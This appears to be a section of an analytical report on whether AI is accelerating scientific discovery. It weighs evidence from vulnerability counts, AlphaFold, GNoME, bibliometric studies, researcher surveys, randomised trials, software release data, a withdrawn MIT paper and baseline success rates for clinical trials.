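A wider count of serious flaws also rose. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed*, looks at flaws that let an attacker break into business systems over the internet without a login or anyone clicking a link. About 126 became public each quarter in 2025, compared with 617 from July to September 2026. Saxe argues that such counts mostly reflect defenders finding more existing flaws. That could make software safer if defenders fix the flaws before attackers use them.

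The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is closer to an outcome indicator. The security firm VulnCheck reported that known exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. By mid-November, the number reported in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck estimated the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before.

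Additional discoveries can be harmful even if the share exploited stays flat. If reports rise from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share stays at 1.4%, the number exploited rises from about 700 to 1,400. The smaller rise in the first half of the year suggests a weaker effect, but attackers often begin using a flaw months or years after it becomes public. Neither figure measures the damage the attacks caused.

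A rise in reported vulnerabilities also partly reflects how hard people are looking. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million worth of access to one of its models for finding and fixing flaws. If people had spent the same amount on older methods, they would also have found more flaws. The vulnerability counts are good evidence that AI can search through complicated code, but they provide little evidence about whether it can create new scientific knowledge.

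### Why proofs and software moved first

In mathematics and software security, a computer can check an answer quickly. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a test attack either works or fails. Developers can use these checks to train models on a very large number of problems. People can then run the trained model many times on the same problem and keep only the answers that pass.

Even a low success rate is then enough. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 60 attempts, the chance that at least one works is

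1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

A biologist might also have 60 ideas, each with a 5% chance of success. If each test takes six months and costs $100,000, testing all the ideas one after another would take 30 years and cost $6 million. Running the tests at the same time would take six months but still cost $6 million.

Progress doesn't accelerate just because results are easy to check. A computer can easily time a program or measure how much a file has shrunk, yet METR saw no clear speedup in optimisation by August. People may have spent less on those tasks, or decades of work may have left little room for improvement. Mathematics had more room because it had thousands of open questions that nobody had yet tried to answer.

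Some questions in the natural sciences may also need only thought and computing power. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project of the University of Michigan institute MICDE, is trying to map these questions, on the hypothesis that they make up a meaningful share of important unsolved problems. For example, a theorist might use published data alone to find an error in a model of how cells divide, but new drugs still have to go through trials.

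The results in mathematics are therefore more direct evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about what it will do for medicine. Models can now prove unsolved theorems, which meets one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, but these proofs do not test the other parts.

A rough calculation shows how much these results should change a forecast for medicine. Suppose a forecaster starts with three cases: a 4% chance of a tenfold speedup in medicine, a 48% chance that AI will be good at research but slow experiments and trials will prevent such a speedup, and a 48% chance that AI will be too weak at original research to matter. The 2026 results were about equally likely in the first two cases, since people on both sides expected mathematics to move first. If the results were only a tenth as likely in the third case, the chance of a tenfold speedup in medicine rises from 4% to 7%.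 Even if they ruled out the third case, it would rise only to 4 ÷ 52, or just under 8%.

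## Output measures in biology, chemistry and materials science

In biology, chemistry and materials science, a forecaster can count the predictions AI makes, the experiments that confirm them, the research that builds on them, and the drugs or materials that work. AI has multiplied the number of predictions. Only protein structures and crystals have a long enough record to show how much that increase has raised the other three counts.

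### AlphaFold's effect on other biologists

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind had released 365,000 predictions by the end of July 2021 and more than 200 million by the end of July 2022. That is over 1,500 times the roughly 130,000 different structures that experimenters had found in five decades.

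In *AI in Science*, a study supported by DeepMind, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced how other researchers used AlphaFold's predictions. They counted researchers as building on AlphaFold if their papers cited it, directly or through a chain of other papers. They compared these researchers with other structural biologists whose earlier careers looked similar, and ran the same comparison for researchers who built on other recent advances in the field.

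Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive of these structures, than the comparison group, but published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite their work. Researchers who built on other recent advances had similar gains in papers and patent citations, so some of the benefit may come from working on any fashionable topic.

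Papers that built on AlphaFold were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited by a clinical article, but the researchers who built on it had no detectable increase in clinical citations. Both results can hold if, for example, a scientist whose work clinical articles already cited starts using AlphaFold. That scientist's AlphaFold papers then receive clinical citations, but the scientist's total doesn't rise. Innovation Growth Lab, the institute behind the study, calls the effect on applied research "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*.

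Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the whole field instead of AlphaFold's users. After excluding near-duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank, they found that experimenters were depositing structures at almost the same rate as before July 2021.

The two studies are easier to reconcile once one knows how many people use the tool. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. Suppose AlphaFold caused the scientists behind those papers to produce 47% more structures than they otherwise would have. Without it, 100 structures would have been

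79.5 + 20.5 ÷ 1.47 = 93.4

The field's output would therefore have risen by only 7%, which is hard to detect in a noisy series. The true effect is smaller if more productive scientists adopted AlphaFold sooner.

AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins people studied. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects devoted to unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The share stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above its old trend. One reason is that AlphaFold can supply a starting shape for unfamiliar proteins. The most common experimental method works best when researchers can start from the known shape of a similar protein, which unfamiliar proteins lack. Hill and Stein report that by early 2024, more than half of the starting shapes researchers named for such proteins came from AlphaFold.

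Hill and Stein also measured the effect on research that uses protein structures. Of roughly 570,000 important proteins, about 8% already had an experimental structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little new information about them and much more about the other 92%. The number of papers about proteins without an experimental structure, on subjects such as their function and role in disease, rose by 16 to 25% relative to proteins that had one, and by 35 to 40% by 2024.

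This comparison can't distinguish additional research from research that moved from one group to the other, but it suggests an upper limit on the speedup. Before AlphaFold, the average protein with a structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average protein without one. The 92% of proteins without structures therefore attracted between 39% and 56% of all papers. A 40% increase in those papers would raise the total by 16% to 22% if none of it came at the expense of other proteins. Research on proteins had therefore sped up by a factor of at most about 1.2 three years after AlphaFold's release.

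Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research, where scientists test whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep much of this work private. A lack of suitable proteins is an unlikely explanation. By one estimate they cite, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that drug developers have little use for a protein's shape until biologists have shown that the protein matters in a disease. AlphaFold can't show that, so its record is only weak evidence about a future AI that could.

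### From predicted crystals to useful materials

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. It described them as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, which implies a normal pace of about 2,750 crystals a year. DeepMind also reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, or about three months of progress at that pace. These 736 crystals show that some of GNoME's predictions were accurate, but they are not a gain from AI, because the laboratories made them without its help.

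Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a random sample from the 384,870 compositions that DeepMind listed as most stable. According to 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*, they found none that was at once credible, useful and novel, though they expected the full list to contain some strikingly new compounds. Finding none in a sample doesn't rule that out. If they had checked 300 compositions and found none that met all three criteria, as many as 1% of the list, or about 3,800 compositions, could still meet them.

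Cheetham and Seshadri also told Nature that more than 18,000 of the predicted compounds (about 5% of the list) contain extremely scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium. They doubt that any of these compounds could become a useful material. Other critics say that many of the crystals duplicate known ones and have called for the retraction of DeepMind's paper, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a news story reposted on an investors' forum.

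Making the crystals is slow even with robots. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, AI chooses the compounds and recipes, a robot arm measures, mixes and heats the ingredients, and automated equipment analyses the product (Helix, 2026). In 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that none was new. Even at the reported rate, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make everything on GNoME's list.

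AlphaFold was trained on experimental measurements of exactly what it had to predict, an advantage GNoME lacked. GNoME predicts whether a crystal would be stable, but a stable crystal may be impossible to make or have no use. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) attribute this gap to scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and argue that AI will produce real materials only in combination with deep chemical knowledge.

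Companies are trying to produce the missing data themselves. *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025), a notice from MIT's materials science department, describes Lila Sciences as one of a new generation of companies whose AI plans and runs experiments in automated laboratories. The forum post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* is by a more sceptical writer, who knows of no new material that has come out of GNoME and infers from job advertisements that the new companies still underinvest in experiments. Automated laboratories could change this quickly, but the evidence for that would be materials that other people can make and use.

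### What papers and citations measure

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publications and citations, cover far more of science than the work on AlphaFold. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify the papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

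The first figure is a poor estimate of a speedup because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The figure also depends on the study's method. Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators, quotes the 2024 draft of the same study, in which AI users published only 67% more papers. Most of the data also predate large language models.

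Hao and colleagues also report that AI narrows the range of topics that science studies. They placed each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. The distance from the centre of a batch of papers to its most remote paper was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, a sign that they were not building a connected new field. But AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so a narrower range among them doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed.

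AlphaFold had the opposite effect on structural biology, and Sun and colleagues suggest why. In their model, what matters is how much a tool improves the chance of success on each kind of project:

relative gain = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 20% to 40% for an unfamiliar one. The chance rises by a factor of 1.1 for the familiar protein and 2 for the unfamiliar one, which gives scientists a reason to move towards unfamiliar proteins. A tool that works only where data are plentiful gives them a reason to stay with familiar ones. Whether AI narrows science therefore depends on which tools scientists use.

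Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) report more encouraging evidence in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After adjusting for differences such as the scientists' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated that a paper had a 5% chance of being novel if it used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8% if it used one, and 16% if it used both. Papers that used both were also the most likely to be among the 1% most cited.

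This too is a correlation, and it may reflect leading institutions' better access to supercomputers. Just under 1% of papers in 2024 acknowledged a supercomputer, and 16% of those used AI, so the combination appeared in at most 0.16% of papers. Even if the combination caused the whole rise from 5 to 16%, it would increase the number of novel papers in science by less than 0.4%.

Simple counts of AI papers are an even weaker measure of the pace of discovery. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. At that rate, the number would grow tenfold in ten years even if science did not speed up. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Quo Vadis?* that papers mentioning AI in the Nature journals increased more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, far more than any plausible increase in the pace of science. Stanford HAI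 describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short, and repeatedly notes that AI can propose far more than scientists have the resources to test.

### The argument that AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that more papers can mean less progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. In one survey, for example, scientists comparing Nobel Prize-winning discoveries rated those of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s.

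Extra papers could do harm by using up scientists' attention. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and its members have time to read 500. If they choose at random, they find 50 of the important ones. If AI raises the total to 3,000 and the number of important papers to 150, they find only 25, even though there are more to find. In practice, when there are too many papers to read, scientists rely on those that are already famous, which makes it harder for new ideas to spread.

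AI can also spread errors. Narayanan and Kapoor have collected mistakes in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI, which found no clinically useful tools. They worry that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep wrong theories, as happened in astronomy, where Earth-centred models predicted the planets' movements well.

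The historical evidence does not establish that publishing more papers slows scientific progress. If progress stayed constant while papers multiplied, the extra papers failed to speed it up, but they may not have slowed it. Perhaps ideas became harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress has clearly declined relative to money and effort, but that the decline is less clear for overall progress, which the speedup factor measures. The measures they use also have flaws. One, based on citation patterns, fails to classify AlphaFold as a disruptive advance.

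The dispute is about whether findings can be checked as fast as they are produced. AI might help with both, for instance by choosing what to read or by finding errors in papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe projects that already try to find errors. A forecaster can test Narayanan and Kapoor's view by tracking both how many findings scientists publish and how many hold up.

### Ranking the indicators

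The table orders five possible indicators by how soon they would respond to a speedup. The lags for replicated findings and drug targets are rough judgments.

| Indicator | How soon it moves | How easily people can inflate it | How closely it tracks verified knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted structures | Days | Very easily, with more computing | Loosely |
| Papers | Months | Easily | Loosely |
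| Confirmed structures | About 16 months | With some effort, through near-duplicates | Closely, but only for shapes |
| Replicated findings | 2 to 4 years | With difficulty, if outsiders choose the sample | Closely |
| Validated drug targets | 5 years or more | With difficulty, if the definition stays fixed | Very closely |

The fastest indicators are also the least reliable. Even in its highest-confidence predictions, AlphaFold puts about 10% of amino acids in a meaningfully wrong position, according to a comparison that Hill and Stein cite. Paper counts can rise because writing has become easier. In a study reported in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, researchers who adopted language models began posting a third to a half more papers. The increases were largest among people whose first language was not English, which suggests that much of the gain came from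 help with writing.

Confirmed structures are a good compromise, but scientists sometimes deposit hundreds of nearly identical ones in one day, which inflates the raw count. Hill and Stein removed 27% of the archive's entries for this reason. Researchers typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data, and the archive makes it public about five months later.

### Three measures to track

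Confirmed structures, replicated findings and validated drug targets together cover the early, middle and late parts of a ten-year window. Each needs a fixed definition and a baseline before the forecast begins.

| Measure | Baseline per year | Twofold speedup | Tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct protein structures confirmed by experiment | About 8,500 | 17,000 | 85,000 |
| Findings that would replicate, in an imagined field | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
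| Proteins newly validated as drug targets | About 10 | 20 | 100 |

The first baseline is the average from 2017 to early 2024 in Hill and Stein's cleaned data. A rise to 85,000 would be obvious within two or three years. A flat count would be harder to interpret, because experimenters may stop confirming shapes that AI already predicts well. Counting unfamiliar proteins separately would help, because experiments add the most for those structures.

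For the second measure, someone would draw a random sample of, say, 200 new findings each year and pay independent laboratories to repeat the experiments. The estimate is

verified findings = findings published × share that replicate

In a hypothetical field, scientists publish 10,000 findings a year and half of them replicate, which gives 5,000 verified findings. If publications tripled and the share that replicates fell to a third, the field would have 10,000 verified findings. If the share fell to a sixth, the total would still be 5,000, despite 20,000 more publications. Trying to replicate a sample of 200 findings would be enough to tell these cases apart, because the standard error of the estimated share is only about 3 percentage points. The main obstacle is the cost of repeating the experiments.

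A protein would count as a validated target once a drug that acts on it had helped patients in a controlled trial. Approved drugs act on about 675 of 4,500 proteins (15%). If drug developers reached that number over roughly 70 years, they added about ten a year. The true baseline is somewhat higher, because some drugs help patients in a trial but never win approval. At an average of ten a year, chance alone could easily produce 15 in one year, so a doubling would take several years to detect. A hundred in one year could not be chance, but that is unlikely to happen before the second half of the window, even if AI found the right proteins on the first day.

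## Experiments and surveys on researchers who use AI

Counting replicated findings or validated drug targets takes years. Studies of researchers at work can take only months, but they often measure tasks, such as doing a calculation or writing code, rather than discoveries. Studies that measure something closer to a finished result have tended to find smaller gains from AI.

### Tasks that AI can do alone

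In theoretical physics, AI can already do most well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs but got no hints, reached the right final answer on 49 for a total of $116. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found that the model was right.

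The test covered only the last stage of a physicist's work. Its problems require extending a known method to a slightly different case, such as moving a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. A physicist must first choose a theory to study, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues found AI agents weaker at these earlier steps. The agents proposed problems about uninteresting details and were slow to switch to an easier, related problem when they got stuck. These are impressions, not measurements, but they would help explain why no agent had made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026.

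How much this speeds up physics depends on the share of physicists' time spent on such calculations, which the test did not measure. If the share is 40%, the formula for partial speedups gives a maximum overall speedup of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) ran a smaller, direct test of how well AI agents choose the next experiment. They took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories and gave the agents the evidence available at the time. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

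The gap between 98% in physics and 41% in biology exaggerates the difference between the fields because Chandra and colleagues kept problems that were easy for AI, while Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed trivially. Laboratories may also have had good options other than the one they chose.

### Time that scientists say they save

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

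Even at face value, this is a modest speedup. A scientist who works 45 hours a week can now do the same work in 38, and so can do 45 ÷ 38 = 1.18 times as much in a full week. At that rate, a decade would produce about as much progress as 12 years did before. The gain could be smaller, because scientists have to check what AI produces. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains 5.25 hours and can do 1.13 times as much.

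People can usually say whether they use a tool and what for, but they are much worse at estimating how long the work would have taken without it, because they never observe that. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task that 16 experienced programmers took on. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. An error that large would more than cancel the scientists' estimated saving of seven hours, which is about 16% of a 45-hour week. The trial was small and tools have improved since, so it doesn't show that the scientists are wrong, but it does mean that their estimate can't replace a measurement.

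The choice of respondents can also inflate the average. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, which Hall points out may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Some much bolder figures rest on the same kind of evidence. Kosmos, an AI system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, supposedly does six months of research in a day. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, traces this figure to estimates by early users. Forecasts by scientists are weaker evidence still, because they show only what people expect to happen. The 97.6% in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) comes from asking 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

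In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The answers about backlogs may be the survey's most useful, because a scientist can observe a growing backlog without guessing what would have happened without AI. However, cuts to a laboratory's budget could also make a backlog grow.

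As with drug candidates, a longer list of ideas leads to more results only if the laboratory chooses better ones to test or can test more of them. Robots could help, but James Zou, who builds AI-run virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments that can be automated so far are mostly in chemistry. He said work with animals is much harder to automate.

Usage records avoid some of the problems of relying on researchers' memory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. About a third of them were for data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).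 However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought ideas and data gathering mattered more to their results. Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so making it instant would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.276) ≈ 1.38.

### Trials that assign AI at random

Unlike surveys, randomised trials have a control group. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial on social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. In March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

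Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents before the trial, and they did produce more research than people who had not. This could be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner, or because early adopters had more time to learn the tool and finish papers with it. If the first explanation is right, AI did not cause all of the large gains that bibliometric studies report for scientists who use it.

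The lack of extra papers after six months is weak evidence against a speedup, because social science projects take longer than that. If a typical project takes 18 months, papers from projects that began in the spring of 2026 will appear in late 2027, so few extra papers would have appeared by October even if the tool worked very well. Many people in the control group also used AI: 28% used it to check whether their results held up under different methods, compared with 39% of those who got free access. The trial therefore compared more AI use with less, which probably understates the full effect. But starting a project takes little effort, and the additional projects may be ones that researchers had rightly put off.

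The claim that AI will accelerate science depends more on laboratory work, where the randomised evidence comes from novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could teach amateurs skills that might help them make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to either the leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

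Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to fall in either group, and there was a 25% chance that exactly four of the nine would fall in the AI group. If AI doubled the chance of success, each success had a two in three chance of falling in the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was 10%. The likelihood ratio for no effect over a doubling is therefore only about 2.4. For no effect over a tripling, it is 6.3.

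Other results in the trial were more favourable to AI. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI being useful, but not with a gain close to tenfold.

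How long this finding will hold depends on why the novices failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques performed. However, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 did better on the same questions. Better models solve the problem of bad advice, but they are less help to someone who can't yet handle the equipment.

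Unlike these novices, professional biologists already have the manual skills, so AI has less to teach them, but they can also recognise bad advice and ask better questions. A forecaster should therefore give the trial little weight in predicting how much AI will help an experienced laboratory. A trial that randomly assigned current AI models to such laboratories and counted confirmed results after two or three years would be far more informative.

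### From written code to released software

Software is the field where researchers have measured the gain at each step from first draft to finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column is the 30% gain in releases divided by the gain at each step.

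| Step | Output compared with no AI | Gain | Share of the gain that reached releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 1,630% | 2% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 290% | 10% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 180% | 17% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times | 150% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 50% | 60% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 30% | 100% |

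Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, about a sixth as much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes. Their estimate of how much a shortage of human effort limits output implies stronger bottlenecks than the harmonic average that economists use for weak links. In the earlier example of two equally important tasks, making one infinitely productive would raise output by about 26%, rather than doubling it as the harmonic average implies.

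Applying the one-sixth from software to biology would be a guess, because the fraction varies even within software and nobody knows which step in biology corresponds to a commit. The fraction is one-fiftieth when measured from lines of code instead of commits, and it was 10 ÷ 36, or more than a quarter, for the early tools that only completed code. If one-sixth did hold in biology and AI tripled the number of drug candidates, a gain of 200%, approvals would rise by about 33%.

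Software and biology also have different bottlenecks. Code review is mental work, which AI may soon take over, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. That would make the share of an early gain that reaches the final results lower in biology. But the share could also be higher, because an AI that chose better drug targets would reduce failures at every later step, so a small early gain could become a larger one by the end, whereas writing more code does not in itself make each software release more likely to succeed. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. Still, the study gives forecasters good reason to distrust any claim about final results that is based on a measure of early output.

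### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a study of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's summary of the study, teams with the tool made 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it. For about six months, the study seemed to provide the missing evidence from a working laboratory, because it appeared to compare professional scientists with and without the tool and to find gains that reached finished products.

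The paper spread quickly. *Nature*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic* covered it, and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it.

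*Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs* recounts that a computer scientist who knew materials science questioned the work in January 2025. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review. That May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not say what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy. Acemoglu and Autor advised people not to rely on the findings.

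A forecaster in 2024 could not have known this, but could have allowed for the possibility. Suppose the question is whether AI greatly increases discovery in company laboratories. A sound study would have a 50% chance of finding such a striking result if the answer is yes and a 2.5% chance if it is no, a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the data are unreliable, in which case a striking result has a 50% chance of appearing whatever the truth is. The ratio becomes

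(0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 50%) ÷ (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%) = 50 ÷ 7.25 = 6.9

A forecaster who began at 20% would move to 63% rather than 83%. Under these assumptions, the ratio could not exceed 10 even if a sound study never found such a result by mistake. Only a second study with different data can raise that limit.

News stories and official reports about the same paper are not additional studies. Someone who read about the paper in three places and applied the ratio of 6.9 each time would multiply the odds by more than 300 because of one company's data, which outsiders could not examine.

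The discredited paper's data are unreliable, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that AI helps materials scientists. A forecaster who had moved from 20% to 63% should go back to 20%, and not below it. Keeping a record of each likelihood ratio makes this correction easy, because the forecaster can divide the odds by 6.9. It is much harder to correct a remembered general impression that AI has already sped up research.

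## Drug trials and patients' health

Clinical trials give the first direct evidence of whether discoveries made with AI help patients. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a forecaster needs to know how often ordinary drugs succeed before drawing strong conclusions from the results of a few AI-discovered ones.

### How often ordinary drugs succeed

The phase success rate is the share of drugs in one trial phase that go on to the next. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) calculated these rates from the records of about 186,000 trials between 2000 and 2015. They counted each pairing of a drug and a disease as one programme, so a drug tested against three cancers counts three times. Of the programmes that entered phase 1, 13.8% ended in approval. They got 6.9% when they applied the method of earlier studies to the same records.

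The two methods treat missing records differently. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 2 and 40 pass, but the database lacks the phase 2 records for 20 of those that passed. The older method counts 20 successes among 80 drugs, or 25%. Wong and colleagues instead trace each drug across phases. If a drug appears in phases 1 and 3, they infer that it passed phase 2, which recovers the true 40%. But they can't recover missing failures in the same way. A drug whose failed phase 2 trial is missing appears to have stopped after phase 1, so their estimate of the phase 2 success rate can be too high. The true rate may therefore lie between the two estimates.

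Investors often quote estimates of a drug's chance of approval from the data service Biomedtracker, which published two editions of the estimates with the trade association BIO. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) reports that the estimate has fallen with every edition, from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6%, 7.9% and then 6.7%.

| Step | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 |
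|---|---|---|
| Pass phase 1 | 66.4% | 47.3% |
| Pass phase 2 | 58.3% | 28.0% |
| Pass phase 3 and win approval | 59.0% | 50.5% |
| Whole path from phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 6.7% |

The rates in the middle column don't multiply to 13.8%, because a drug still in phase 2 or 3 counts as having passed phase 1 but is left out of the calculation for the whole path.

The phase 1 success rate has changed most. Chancellor puts it at over 75% in 2006–08 and below 40% in 2021–23. Companies used to test mainly for safety in phase 1, often in healthy volunteers. They now enrol more patients, look for early signs of benefit, and stop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. A high phase 1 success rate can therefore mean that a company has good drugs or that it screens them less strictly at that stage.

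Approval rates also vary by disease. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes won approval, compared with 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases. AI companies that moved from cancer to vaccines would therefore have a higher success rate even if their drugs were no better than anyone else's.

### How long trials take

IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, had reported 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The 2025 figure reversed that decline and matched the 2022 peak.

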